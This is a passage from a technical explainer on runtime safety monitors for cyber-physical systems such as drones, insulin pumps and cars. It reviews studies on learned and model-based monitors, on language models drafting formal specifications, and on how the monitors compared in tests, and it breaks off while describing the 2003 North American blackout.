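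| Confidence in each assumption of a proof | The proof applies with about the stated probability | Each confidence value is accurate, and the way of merging them fits their dependence |
| An additional alarm | The original safety proof, unchanged | The fallback is safe whenever it starts |
| A draft of the formal rules | Whatever a checker proves about the rules | The rules match what people meant |

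### A physical model with a learned correction

A designer who allows for large model errors gets an overcautious monitor, and one who allows for small errors may lose the guarantee. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use flight data to set the allowance. They model a small drone's vertical motion as

acceleration = k u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x),

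where u is the motor command, k and k₀ are measured constants, and d(x) stands for every force the model leaves out. It depends on the state x, which consists of altitude and vertical speed.

Subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one gives a reading of d in the current state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered readings, is then used to estimate the mean and standard deviation of d in every state. The standard deviation is small near states the drone has visited and large elsewhere. The allowance is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that has a 95% probability of containing d in any given state, according to the Gaussian process. A Hamilton–Jacobi calculation finds the states from which the drone can stay safe against any force within the allowance.

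Suppose the drone is falling at 3 m/s and full thrust would slow it by 6 m/s² if the model were exact. It would need 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75 m to stop. If forces missing from the model could accelerate it downward by up to 1.5 m/s², it would need 1.0 m. If flight data reduced that acceleration limit to 0.5 m/s², 0.82 m would be enough, and the drone could safely fly lower.

Recalculating the safe states can take seconds or minutes, and the old allowance may be wrong in the meantime. The monitor therefore keeps updating the Gaussian process and computes the probability that d is still within the old allowance at the current state. For example, if the original estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the allowance runs from −0.98 to 0.98 m/s². If new readings shift the mean to −0.8, the probability falls from 95% to 64%. When the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safe controller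 takes over, even if the drone is well inside the supposedly safe region.

In one flight, the drone recalculated its safe region after only 10 seconds of data, and the new region was too large. The readings of d kept approaching the edge of the allowance, so the safe controller intervened several times and kept the drone away from the floor. When the drone recalculated with 20 seconds of data, the region was smaller and these interventions stopped. In another test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone avoided the airflow when it used the confidence check, but hit the ground repeatedly without it.

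The strongest version of the guarantee covers the whole future. The value V of a state is the smallest safety margin the controller can secure from there. Before the drone becomes unsafe, V has to fall through every level between its current value and zero. If the allowance is correct in all states at one of those levels, the safe controller can stop the decline there. The model can therefore be wrong in many other places without invalidating the guarantee.

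The probability that an entire level is correct is hard to compute, because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. A 95% probability at each point doesn't ensure 95% for the whole level. If errors at 25 points were independent, the allowance would be correct at all of them only 28% of the time. Errors at neighbouring points tend to coincide, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be well below 95%.

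The flights used a faster check that considers only the current state. It guarantees, with at least the chosen probability, that the safe controller can keep V from falling at that moment. Fisac and colleagues call this a useful heuristic because it doesn't ensure safety later.

Both versions assume that d depends only on the state and varies roughly as smoothly as specified in the Gaussian process. The fan broke this assumption because turning it on changed the force at a given altitude. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that test, and the drone's success in it is experimental evidence. The safe controller also relied on the model that the monitor had just flagged as unreliable. Flying higher happened to take the drone out of the airflow, but it might have been dangerous with a different disturbance. If d changes slowly over time, engineers can add time as an input to the Gaussian process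 so that old readings count for less.

The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many state variables, and the drone's model had only two. Researchers are still developing the combination, for example in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026).

### A pessimistic model and a calibrated estimate

When sensors are noisy, a monitor needs to account for uncertainty about both the current state and the future. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) combines a deliberately pessimistic model for predicting future states with a statistical estimate of the current one.

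Their example has two leaking water tanks that share one supply. Each tank holds 100 units and loses 4.3 per step, and the supply adds 13.5 units to one tank at a time. The monitor estimates the probability that neither tank will empty or overflow in the next ten steps. The model divides the water levels into one-unit intervals. It allows a transition from one interval to another if any level in the first could lead to the second, and the calculation assumes the least favourable of the allowed transitions.

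The researchers calculated the resulting probability of safety for all 51,005 combinations of water levels and commands and stored the results in a table. This took about 24 hours on a server. During operation, the monitor only has to look up the values for the current command and average them, weighting each by the probability of its state, as the monitor in the runway example did with risks.

Suppose the estimator gives an 80% probability to a state with a stored safety of 0.99 and 20% to one with 0.60. The probability-weighted average is 0.912. A monitor that used only the most likely state would report 0.99.

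The theorem is that whenever the monitor reports a probability p, the system stays safe with probability at least p. This requires a calibrated estimator, meaning that states it gives a 20% probability occur 20% of the time. If the two states in the example were really equally likely, the correct average would be 0.795, and the reported 0.912 would be too high.

The theorem also requires the model to be pessimistic in every state. The way the model treats water levels ensures this for the physics, but Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it for perception. They took the sensor and estimator errors from simulations, which show average behaviour. Designers also often don't know which change to these errors would make the model more pessimistic. For instance, a sensor that reads too high makes an empty tank more likely but an overflow less likely.

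In 500 simulated runs, 74 of which ended with an empty or overflowing tank, the reported probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.25 percentage points. With a single best estimate of the water levels, the average difference was 1.6 points. These averages give the most weight to the probabilities reported most often, so they are less informative about rare warnings.

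The theorem also assumes that, once the true state is known, the monitor's report carries no additional information about safety. One result casts some doubt on this assumption, because the monitor distinguished safe from unsafe situations almost as well as a version that knew the true state. Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the spread of the estimate also indicates how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the report does carry additional information, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

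### A separate monitor for each assumption

A proof about a complex system may depend on more assumptions than a single monitor can check. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses one monitor for each assumption and combines the monitors' outputs into a probability that the proof applies.

They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it. A neural network steers the vehicle. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle starts from a position and heading for which verification succeeded and then moves as the model predicts. One monitor estimates the probability that the vehicle is at such a position and heading, and the other tests whether the latest readings fit the model. They then adjust each monitor's output using recorded runs, so that when a monitor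 outputs 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time.

The simplest way to merge the two is to multiply them. If the monitors report 0.95 and 0.90, the combined confidence is 0.855. Because the system is safe whenever both assumptions hold,

P(safe) ≥ P(both assumptions hold).

A value that doesn't overestimate the right-hand side therefore doesn't overestimate safety, but it may underestimate it, because a system can stay safe by luck after an assumption fails. In the tests, this happened in 6% of such cases for the underwater vehicle and 18% for a second system, a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill.

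The theorem about the product is much weaker than the product itself suggests. If the product is x and the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, it guarantees a probability of at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

as long as both factors are positive. With errors of 5 percentage points, a combined confidence of 90% guarantees only 0.85² = 72%. The theorem also covers only two assumptions and requires them to be independent once the combined confidence is known.

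Merging the monitors helped in the tests. For the underwater vehicle, the individual monitors scored a safe case above an unsafe one 80% and 66% of the time, and their product did so 82% of the time. For the car, the individual monitors did so 70% and 67% of the time, and their product 78%. But in the worst of ten confidence bands, the product exceeded the observed share of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points for both systems. More cautious calibration removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

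Assuming independence made little difference to the worst case in the earlier example of a proof that needs ten assumptions, but it matters more when a proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work. If each sensor works 90% of the time, independence would give a 99% chance that at least one works, but the true chance could be as low as 90% if the same cause disables both. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be cautious when violations share a cause.

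A single confidence value can also hide the sources of the evidence behind it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal proofs, statistical estimates and simulation results differ too much to combine into one score. For example, if a safety proof assumes good brakes and the confidence value falls to 60%, an operator needs to know whether the brakes or the camera caused the drop.

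### A learned alarm inside a verified envelope

A verified envelope is a set of states from which a fallback controller can provably keep the system safe, such as the recoverable states in the Simplex design. Engineers can add a learned alarm without repeating the proof if that alarm can only start the fallback earlier. The rule is

start the fallback if the envelope requires it OR the learned alarm sounds.

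In the earlier braking example, the envelope assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and starts braking 35 m from the obstacle. Suppose a camera-based classifier starts braking at 60 m when it detects a wet road. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², the car needs 50 m and stops in time. If the classifier misses the wet road, the car brakes at 35 m and hits the obstacle at 44 km/h, as it would have without the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a dry road for a wet one, the car brakes 25 m too early. The learned alarm can therefore help when the envelope's model is wrong, but it isn't guaranteed to.

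The drone's confidence check follows the same rule, since it can add interventions but can't cancel one that the safe region requires. The drone's learned allowance for missing forces, however, determines the size of the safe region. When 10 seconds of data made that region too large, the error therefore affected the safe region as well as performance.

If engineers use a classifier to suppress an envelope's false alarms, the fallback starts only when both the envelope and the classifier raise an alarm, instead of when either does. One wrong classification can then keep the fallback from starting in time, so the proof no longer applies.

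Extra alarms are harmless to safety only if the fallback is safe whenever it starts. If the envelope's specification ignores following traffic, a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision even if the proof is correct.

Interventions also reduce performance. In another flight by Fisac and colleagues, the learning controller began with no useful settings and let the drone fall. The safe controller caught it near the floor, and after about 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its intended path. But frequent interventions slowed the learning, because the data recorded during them didn't show what the learning controller's own commands would have done.

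### Rules drafted by a language model

All of these designs need a formal specification, and writing one takes expertise. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed having language models draft the specifications and monitor rules, and having independent tools check them. If a check fails, the tool returns an error or a counterexample, and the language model revises its draft. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because only drafts that pass the checks go into use. The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't test a complete monitor built this way.

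The difficulty is that a checker can verify only what someone has stated formally. Take the requirement "if the gap is below 10 m, the car must be braking", which is

G (gap < 10 → braking),

where the arrow means "implies". If the language model reverses the implication, the result is

G (braking → gap < 10).

The reversed formula is valid and a car can satisfy it, but a monitor that used it would raise no alarm if the car never braked and a false alarm if the car braked early. A test run with a gap of 5 m and no braking would expose the error, because the run violates the correct formula but satisfies the reversed one. Someone would have to choose that test and know that the run should fail.

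Language models make mistakes of this kind. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One required a navigation system to average two modules' readings unless it switched to a single module or regained its GPS signal. GPT-4o, an older model, left out the implication in this requirement, and its later attempts built on the mistake. It also treated "unless" as a simple "not" instead of the intended "until".

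More recent results are encouraging. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements five times each. The models included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. People judged whether the 450 resulting formulas had the right meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa concluded that general-purpose language models can already help translate requirements into temporal logic without special training.

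One of the study's measures, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If three of a model's five formulas are right, pass@1 is 60%, but pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the five must include a correct one. A high pass@3 helps only if someone can tell which formula is correct. The study also measured how often a language model repeated the same answer, but a model can repeat a mistake. To help non-specialists judge the formulas, the researchers asked for an explanation linking each part of a formula to the original wording, and discussed a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

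Zheng and colleagues recommend a restricted intermediate language, which limits what a draft can contain and makes the draft easier to check. They cite TARGET, a system in which a language model translates traffic rules into such a language and other software then checks the translation and turns it into driving tests.

### Are two monitors safer than one?

Suppose a model-based monitor and a learned monitor each miss 10% of hazards. If the system responds when either raises an alarm, it fails to respond only when both miss the same hazard. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of hazards.

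Independence is a strong assumption, because some hazards are harder for every monitor. Say that 90% of hazards are ordinary and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are unusual and each monitor misses 82%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

of hazards, almost seven times the expected 1%.

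A shared simulator can hide this problem. If it produces only ordinary hazards, both monitors will miss just 0.04% of them in testing. For example, the earlier artificial pancreas simulations included no meals. A learned monitor trained on those simulations and a model-based monitor with thresholds fitted to them would both lack information about meals, however different their algorithms were.

Monitors can share other weaknesses. A faulty radar can mislead every monitor that reads it, and a hazard left out of the specification is left out of every monitor built from it. The underwater vehicle's two monitors relied on the same model of its motion, so an error in that model could distort both confidence values. Wang and colleagues warn of such shared failures in systems where one learned network both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions. A network that misses an obstacle when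 planning a route may miss it again when assessing that route. Similarly, a language model that misreads a requirement may repeat the error when it writes the tests.

Combining a model-based monitor with a learned one doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. For example, a residual test based on equations and the learned monitor that detected the most attacks at the water-treatment plant can both miss slow drift. Different sensors, separately collected data and tests over different time spans are more likely to reduce shared errors than a second algorithm alone.

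A second monitor also affects false alarms. Take a million time windows, 100 of them hazardous, and monitors that each detect 90% of hazards and raise false alarms in 1% of safe windows. If all errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for responding | Hazards detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 |
| Either of two monitors | 99 | 19,898 |
| Both of two monitors | 81 | 100 |
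| At least two of three monitors | 97 | 298 |

With the "either" rule, the second monitor detects nine more hazards but adds about 1,100 false alarms for each. Lowering the alarm threshold of a single monitor might detect as many hazards with fewer false alarms, so a fair test compares the pair with one monitor at the same false-alarm rate. The vote among three monitors looks much better, but it also depends the most on the monitors making independent errors. If they always made the same errors, every row would be identical to the first.

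Engineers can avoid assuming that the monitors miss hazards independently by testing them together and counting the hazards that they all miss. This takes as many realistic test hazards as testing a single monitor. If at least one monitor catches each of 299 such hazards, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the combination misses at most 1% of hazards.

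## Which monitors did better when tested on the same system?

No kind of monitor did best in every comparison. Hand-written rules with fitted thresholds did well on all three systems where researchers tried them, but a neural network did better in driving. In other tests, which monitor did best depended on the amount of data or the quality of a forecast. Researchers were usually testing their own monitor, so the strength of the monitors they compared it with matters as much as the scores.

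### Learned Markov models with probability ranges

Skurka and colleagues compared monitors that first learn a model of the system with monitors that learn to predict risk directly from sensor readings. The learned model is a hidden Markov model in which every transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

Each range starts almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and has a weight n. Suppose the training runs visit a state N times and a certain transition follows k times. Both ends of the range then move towards the observed frequency:

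new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N),

and n grows by N. If the new data contradict the range, the method gives the old range less weight.

For example, a vehicle waiting beside a runway might have a true probability of 0.5 of starting to cross at each step. If n starts at 10, the range is 0.255 to 0.745 after 10 visits and 5 crossings, and 0.451 to 0.549 after 90 visits and 45 crossings.

The monitor calculates risk using the probabilities within the ranges that make the risk highest. Suppose a collision requires two transitions that each have a true probability of 0.5, so the true risk is 25%. With the ranges from 10 visits, the monitor reports 0.745² = 56%. With those from 90 visits, it reports 30%. The reported risk can't be too low as long as every range contains the true probability, because the true model is then among those the monitor considers. Ranges for rarely visited states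 stay wide, so the monitor is most cautious where it has the least data.

But a learned range doesn't always contain the true probability. If the data from the 90 visits arrive in one batch, the range contains 0.5 only about 66% of the time, because it narrows faster than the sampling error shrinks. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but the evidence that the monitor overestimates risk when data are limited comes from their tests.

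The main tests simulated the runway approach described earlier and two robots that could collide. A game of snakes and ladders served as a simple check. All of these systems were Markov models, so the researchers could calculate the best possible risk estimate from the sensor readings and compare the monitors against it. Even a monitor that uses this estimate misses some hazards, because it has the correct probabilities but not the system's exact state.

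The competitors, a standard regression and a neural network with conformal prediction, each received as many training samples as the Markov learner. On the small and medium-sized systems, with all state variables available, the monitor with probability ranges missed fewer hazards than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. It could do so only by overestimating the risk, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would miss none. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's, which is more impressive. Both competitors were clearly less accurate, though Skurka and colleagues give the error rates only as curves.

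The ranges themselves also helped. In one of the robot tests, a Markov model with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the test runs, usually by a little. The version with ranges almost always overestimated it. In an artificial system with dangerous areas that the training runs seldom reached, the model with single probabilities sometimes rated a high risk as low.

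### Missing variables and larger models

Skurka and colleagues repeated some tests with some of the state variables hidden from the learner. In snakes and ladders, the monitor with ranges then underestimated some risks. At some thresholds it missed more hazards than the ideal monitor, though regression missed far more. The proof of convergence doesn't cover these tests, because there may be no single true probability to converge to, as in the earlier example of vehicles with and without permission to cross.

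For a robot test with 2,161 states, the running times were:

| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with ranges | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Markov model with single probabilities | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics card | 1.6 ms |

The learner cut training from about 220 seconds to 110 by choosing which areas to collect more runs from. It calculated the highest and lowest risk that the ranges allow for a sample of readings, then picked the areas where the two were far apart. This method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it made little difference in one of the runway tests.

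The method had not finished training after 12 hours on the largest runway model, which has 21,520 states and 152,170 transitions. On a runway model half that size, and on a version of the largest one with some variables removed, none of the methods learned a reasonable monitor. Skurka and colleagues suspect that training stopped too early and that violations were too rare in the data. The clear successes were all on models with about two thousand states or fewer.

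The comparison also favoured the Markov learner. It received the list of states and possible transitions and trained on the true states of the simulated system, while its competitors worked from sensor readings. The conformal monitor was also designed for systems without random behaviour, which Skurka and colleagues give as the reason for its poor results. The tests show that correct knowledge of a system's structure is valuable, but they don't show that a learned Markov model would beat a neural monitor designed for random systems.

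### Rules with fitted thresholds

Zhou and colleagues compared a wider variety of monitors on two simulators of insulin pump systems and one of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They injected faults into the controllers in 8,820 runs on each pump simulator and 4,800 driving runs.

Their own monitor uses 12 rules for the pumps and 6 for the car. Each rule describes a situation in which a certain command is likely to lead to a hazard. One of the driving rules is

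G (headway < β and closing speed > 0 and closing speed rising and not braking → hazard within time T),

where the headway is the gap divided by the car's speed. Only the threshold β comes from data, namely from runs that ended in a hazard.

For each of these runs, let r be the margin by which it meets the condition, here β − headway. If r is negative, the rule would have missed the hazard. If r is large, the threshold is looser than this hazard requires and may cause false alarms. The fitting procedure minimises the average of

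e^(−r) + r − 1/(r + e^(−2r)),

and requires r to be positive for the runs it uses. The expression is lowest when r is about 0.27. It is 5.4 at r = −2 but only 1.6 at r = 2, so missing a hazard costs more than setting a loose threshold. If the headways in three hazardous runs were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4 s, the best β would be just under 2.5 s. The thresholds that Zhou and colleagues learned for the car were between 2 and 3 s.

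They also trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreeing with the rules, as in the earlier tests with noisy inputs. The penalty is

w × |network's output − rule verdict|,

where the verdict is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise. If a rule applies and the network gives the hazard a probability of 0.2, the extra penalty is 0.8w. The rules in this penalty have rough thresholds that nobody has fitted to data, so they can also push the network towards a wrong answer.

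The other monitors followed medical guidelines, made predictions from equations, or used ordinary neural networks. The F1 scores were:

| Monitor | Glucosym pump simulator | T1DS2013 pump simulator | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.72 | 0.75 | – |
| Prediction from equations | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Rules with rough thresholds | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Rules with fitted thresholds | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
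| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The fitted rules were the only monitor to score at least 0.96 on all three systems. Fitting helped most in driving, where it cut the false-alarm rate from 29% to below 1%. Training with rules improved both networks on Glucosym, but it made the recurrent network worse on the other pump simulator and both networks worse in driving. Zhou and colleagues blame the rough thresholds for the results in driving.

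These scores are for individual moments, with the tolerance window described earlier. Zhou and colleagues also scored whole runs, split at the moment the fault began. On this measure, the recurrent network trained with rules scored highest on both pump simulators (0.87 and 0.92), 0.01 ahead of the fitted rules on each. In driving, the fitted rules and the ordinary recurrent network tied at 0.93. Which monitor came first therefore depended on the scoring method, but the fitted rules were always at or near the top.

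The fitted rules also needed the least computation time, at 15.8 microseconds per check for the pumps and 2.6 for the car. The networks took 16 to 18 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for both systems, so the rules' more important advantage may be that an engineer can read them.

### Why the equation-based monitors scored badly

Zhou and colleagues report an increase in F1 score of up to 4.7 times. This figure comes from the driving test, where the fitted rules scored 0.97 and the equation-based monitor 0.17:

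(0.97 − 0.17) / 0.17 = 4.7.

The equation-based monitor missed 90% of the hazards, and on average its alarms came after the hazard had occurred. It calculated the car's acceleration from the gas and brake commands and raised an alarm if the car would brake at 3 m/s² for at least a second. If a fault makes the car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead, the commands contain no hard braking, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. A monitor that compared the gap with the stopping distance would not have this weakness, so the score of 0.17 is weak evidence against equation-based monitors in general. The fitted rules scored 0.02 lower than the best competitor, the recurrent network.

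The pump results are harder to explain. The equation-based monitor scored 0.96 on one simulator but 0.71 on Glucosym. Its glucose equation and Glucosym's virtual patients come from the same source, so a wrong equation is not the obvious cause of the lower score. The guideline monitor, which makes no predictions, scored almost the same as the equation-based monitor on Glucosym, and each missed about a third of the hazards there.

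Both monitors used the same normal range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, so the alarm limits may be part of the problem. A steady glucose level of 75 mg/dL is inside this range, but its risk index of 5.7 is above the hazard threshold of 5. Most hazards on Glucosym involved low glucose. The limits can't be the whole explanation, because they missed very few hazards on the other simulator.

### One patient's thresholds or everyone's

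A monitor for insulin pumps could use the same thresholds for everyone or separate ones for each patient. Zhou and colleagues compared the options on virtual patients:

| Data used to fit the thresholds | F1 score | False-alarm rate | Share of hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without faults | 0.83 | 1% | 27% |
| Runs with faults from other patients | 0.89 | 8% | 8% |
| Runs with faults from the same patient | 0.96 | 1% | below 0.5% |

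The simulated pump receives a command every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If every check is a separate chance of a false alarm, a rate of 8% means about 23 false alarms a day and a rate of 1% means about 3. So even with personal thresholds, false alarms might annoy a patient.

Personal thresholds also require examples of the same patient coming to harm, which only a simulator can supply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds could be difficult to transfer from a simulated patient to a real one. For a new patient, the results with other people's data are probably a better guide than the 0.96. Engineers could safely record fault-free runs from real patients, but the thresholds fitted to such runs missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

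Zhou and colleagues then used recordings from a six-month clinical trial of a commercial automated insulin system in 168 people. The fitted rules scored 0.86 and the networks trained with rules scored 0.85. The monitors predicted 99.5% of the periods of very high or very low glucose in the data. This is better evidence than a simulation that the rules can work on real patients, but the paper gives no scores for the other monitors on these recordings, so it's unclear whether the fitted rules would beat a standard network or a glucose equation in practice.

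Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce false alarms with a second network that estimates the time left before the hazard. If the estimate is very long, the system discards the alarm. This cut the false-alarm rate by 44% to 62%, depending on the system. However, this is the risky arrangement described earlier, in which a learned component can cancel an alarm, and they do not report how many correct alarms it cancelled.

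### How the amount of data changes the result

An engineer who has only recordings of a system can either learn a model from them and build a monitor on that model, or calculate the monitor's settings directly from the recordings. *Direct vs Indirect Methods for Behavior-based Attack Detection* (Gadginmath, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2022) compares these two approaches on a simulated linear system with three state variables, one input and one output.

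Both versions use the chi-squared test introduced earlier, but they apply it to a whole window of T time steps instead of a single residual. They put all the inputs and outputs from the window into a list Z and raise an alarm if

Zᵀ S⁻¹ Z > λ,

where λ is the alarm threshold. The covariance matrix S describes how the entries of Z normally vary together. For example, a large input may normally lead to a large output two steps later. An attack that breaks this pattern makes the left-hand side larger, even if every single reading looks normal.

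The direct method estimates every entry of S from N recorded runs. For a window of 7 steps, Z has 14 entries and S has 105 distinct entries. Doubling the window to 14 steps raises the number of distinct entries in S to 406. If there are fewer runs than entries in Z, the estimate of S has no inverse and the test cannot be used.

The indirect method fits a linear model that predicts each short stretch of the recording from the one before, then uses the model to calculate S for the whole window. A longer window doesn't add parameters to the model, and every run supplies several pairs of successive stretches to learn from. A run of 14 steps gives 11 pairs if the stretches are three steps long.

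The indirect method did better when there were few runs, and its lead was larger for the longer window. With enough runs, the direct method overtook the indirect one, but it needed more runs to do so when the system was noisier.

The direct method's lead with plentiful data is harder to explain, since Gadginmath and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the correct S. One likely reason is that the indirect method applies its fitted model repeatedly to connect distant time steps, so one error in the model affects many entries of S, while the direct method estimates each entry separately. The indirect method also requires choosing a stretch length, which the direct method doesn't, and it can fit the data poorly if the stretches are too short or too long.

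Gadginmath and colleagues developed both methods, so they had less reason than the other groups to favour one of them. But they tested only one small linear system, and the attack was random noise added to the input and the reading. A slow drift, which several monitors described earlier failed to detect, would have been a harder test. They reported the results as curves averaged over 50 trials, which don't give engineers a fixed number of runs at which to switch methods.

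### Forecasting the future or judging it directly

A similar choice arises when a controller works from camera images and nobody has equations for predicting them. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) compares two kinds of learned predictor for this case. A direct predictor takes recent images and outputs whether the system will be safe after a certain number of frames. A forecasting predictor uses a world model to generate the future image, and a second network classifies that image as safe or unsafe.

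The test systems were a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track and a simulated cart that had to keep a pole upright. Forecasting did worse than direct prediction when predicting far ahead, although the researchers had expected it to do better because a forecaster learns how the system moves. For the racing car, the F1 score of a direct recurrent network fell from 97% at 20 frames ahead to 72% at 200 frames, while the score of a comparable forecasting version fell from 94% to 60%. These scores measure how well the predictors identify safe situations, unlike the earlier F1 scores, which measure how well monitors identify hazards.

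Another forecasting version missed 18% of the unsafe situations at 200 frames, while the direct network missed 38%. But the forecasting version's F1 score was only 36%, so it also classified many safe situations as unsafe.

Two years later, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, repeated the comparison with newer forecasting networks and added small physical cars with cameras. This time they concluded that forecasting was better over long horizons. For the longest horizon on each system, the best results among four direct and four forecasting networks were:

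| | Racing car, 180 frames | Cart and pole, 30 frames | Physical car, 90 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 score, direct | 75.1% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Highest F1 score, forecasting | 79.0% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Fewest unsafe situations missed, direct | 42.8% | 34.4% | 38.7% |
| Fewest unsafe situations missed, forecasting | 34.3% | 28.3% | 36.7% |

Forecasting had a higher F1 score for the racing car and tied on the other two systems. It missed fewer unsafe situations on all three, but the difference for the physical car was small. The best F1 score and the fewest misses often came from different networks, and in those cases an engineer could not have had both in one monitor.

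The change since 2023 came largely from a better forecaster. On the racing car, a forecasting predictor with the older type of recurrent network still scored slightly below its direct counterpart. The winning version used a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to predict a compressed form of the images. The advantage of learning how a system moves therefore depended on how accurately the predictor learned it. Even the best predictors missed more than a quarter of the unsafe situations at the longest horizons, so none would be a sufficient safeguard alone.

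Mao and colleagues argue that at such distances a monitor should output a probability of safety instead of a yes or no. They corrected the networks' probabilities on held-out data and used conformal prediction to limit the remaining error. For the racing car, the average limit was about 9 percentage points, so an output of 80% means roughly 71% to 89%. On all three systems, the limits held in at least 96% of cases on average, compared with a target of 95%. The limit applies only to the average over a group of similar predictions.

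### A test with deliberately shifted images

The 2025 study also measured what happens when forecasts stop looking like real images. Mao and colleagues collected 500 strongly distorted forecasts for each system, labelled them by hand, and gave them to the network that judges whether an image is safe. They also tested a version of the network that adapts during operation without new labels. It makes several altered copies of each new image, for instance by rotating it or changing the contrast, and adjusts itself until it gives a consistent and confident answer for all of them.

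The share of unsafe images that each version classified as safe was:

| System | Standard version, normal images | Standard version, distorted images | Adaptive version, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 53% | 7% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 22% | 17% |
| Physical car | 2.7% | 18% | 9% |

A network that was almost perfect on normal images missed half of the unsafe images when the forecasts were poor. Adaptation helped a lot for the racing car but only a little for the cart. When Mao and colleagues mixed normal and distorted images of the cart, the adaptive version missed 10.0% of the unsafe images and the standard version missed 9.9%.

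These distortions came from the forecaster's own mistakes, so the test measures how an error in one part of a monitor affects the next. It doesn't show how the monitor would perform in fog or with a dirty lens. Mao and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on a direct predictor, so the results can't show which design tolerates mismatch better.

### What the comparisons have in common

In most of these tests, the winning monitor had correct information that its competitors lacked. The Markov learner was given the possible transitions, the fitted rules contained expert knowledge about which commands are dangerous, and the indirect method assumed a linear system and was tested on one. Such information partly replaces data, which is why it helped most when data were scarce. None of the four research groups tested the winning monitor with false information, such as an incomplete list of transitions,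 against a purely learned monitor. Skurka and colleagues came closest when they removed state variables, and the Markov monitor began to underestimate some risks.

The test runs also closely resembled the training runs. Zhou and colleagues fitted their thresholds and trained their networks on the same types of fault that they used in the tests. The rankings could change for a new type of fault. The rules might catch it if it leads to the same dangerous command, or miss it if no rule covers it.

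Hazards were also far more common in the tests than in normal operation. In the 2023 study, Mao and colleagues balanced their data so that half the situations were unsafe. The proportion of hazards affects the monitors' ranking as well as their scores. On Glucosym, the fitted rules missed 2% of hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, for an F1 score of 0.96. The recurrent network trained with rules missed 23% and had a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, for a score of 0.86. Suppose the network's false-alarm rate was 0.1% and only one moment in 10,000 was hazardous. The fitted rules' score would then fall to about 0.02 and the network's to about 0.13, so the network would rank higher.

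## What has happened with monitors in real service?

Most of the tests so far used simulators, and even in the insulin-pump trial, researchers analysed recordings afterwards. Accident investigations add evidence about unplanned failures. They show how monitors fail but not how often, because investigators don't write reports about days when the monitor worked.

### A grid model with the wrong lines in it

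On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw the reliability of the grid in northern Ohio, where the trouble began. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows. A second program used the result to predict what would happen if another line or power plant failed. Both programs needed the model to show correctly which lines were in service, but the links that updated this information automatically didn't yet cover every line.

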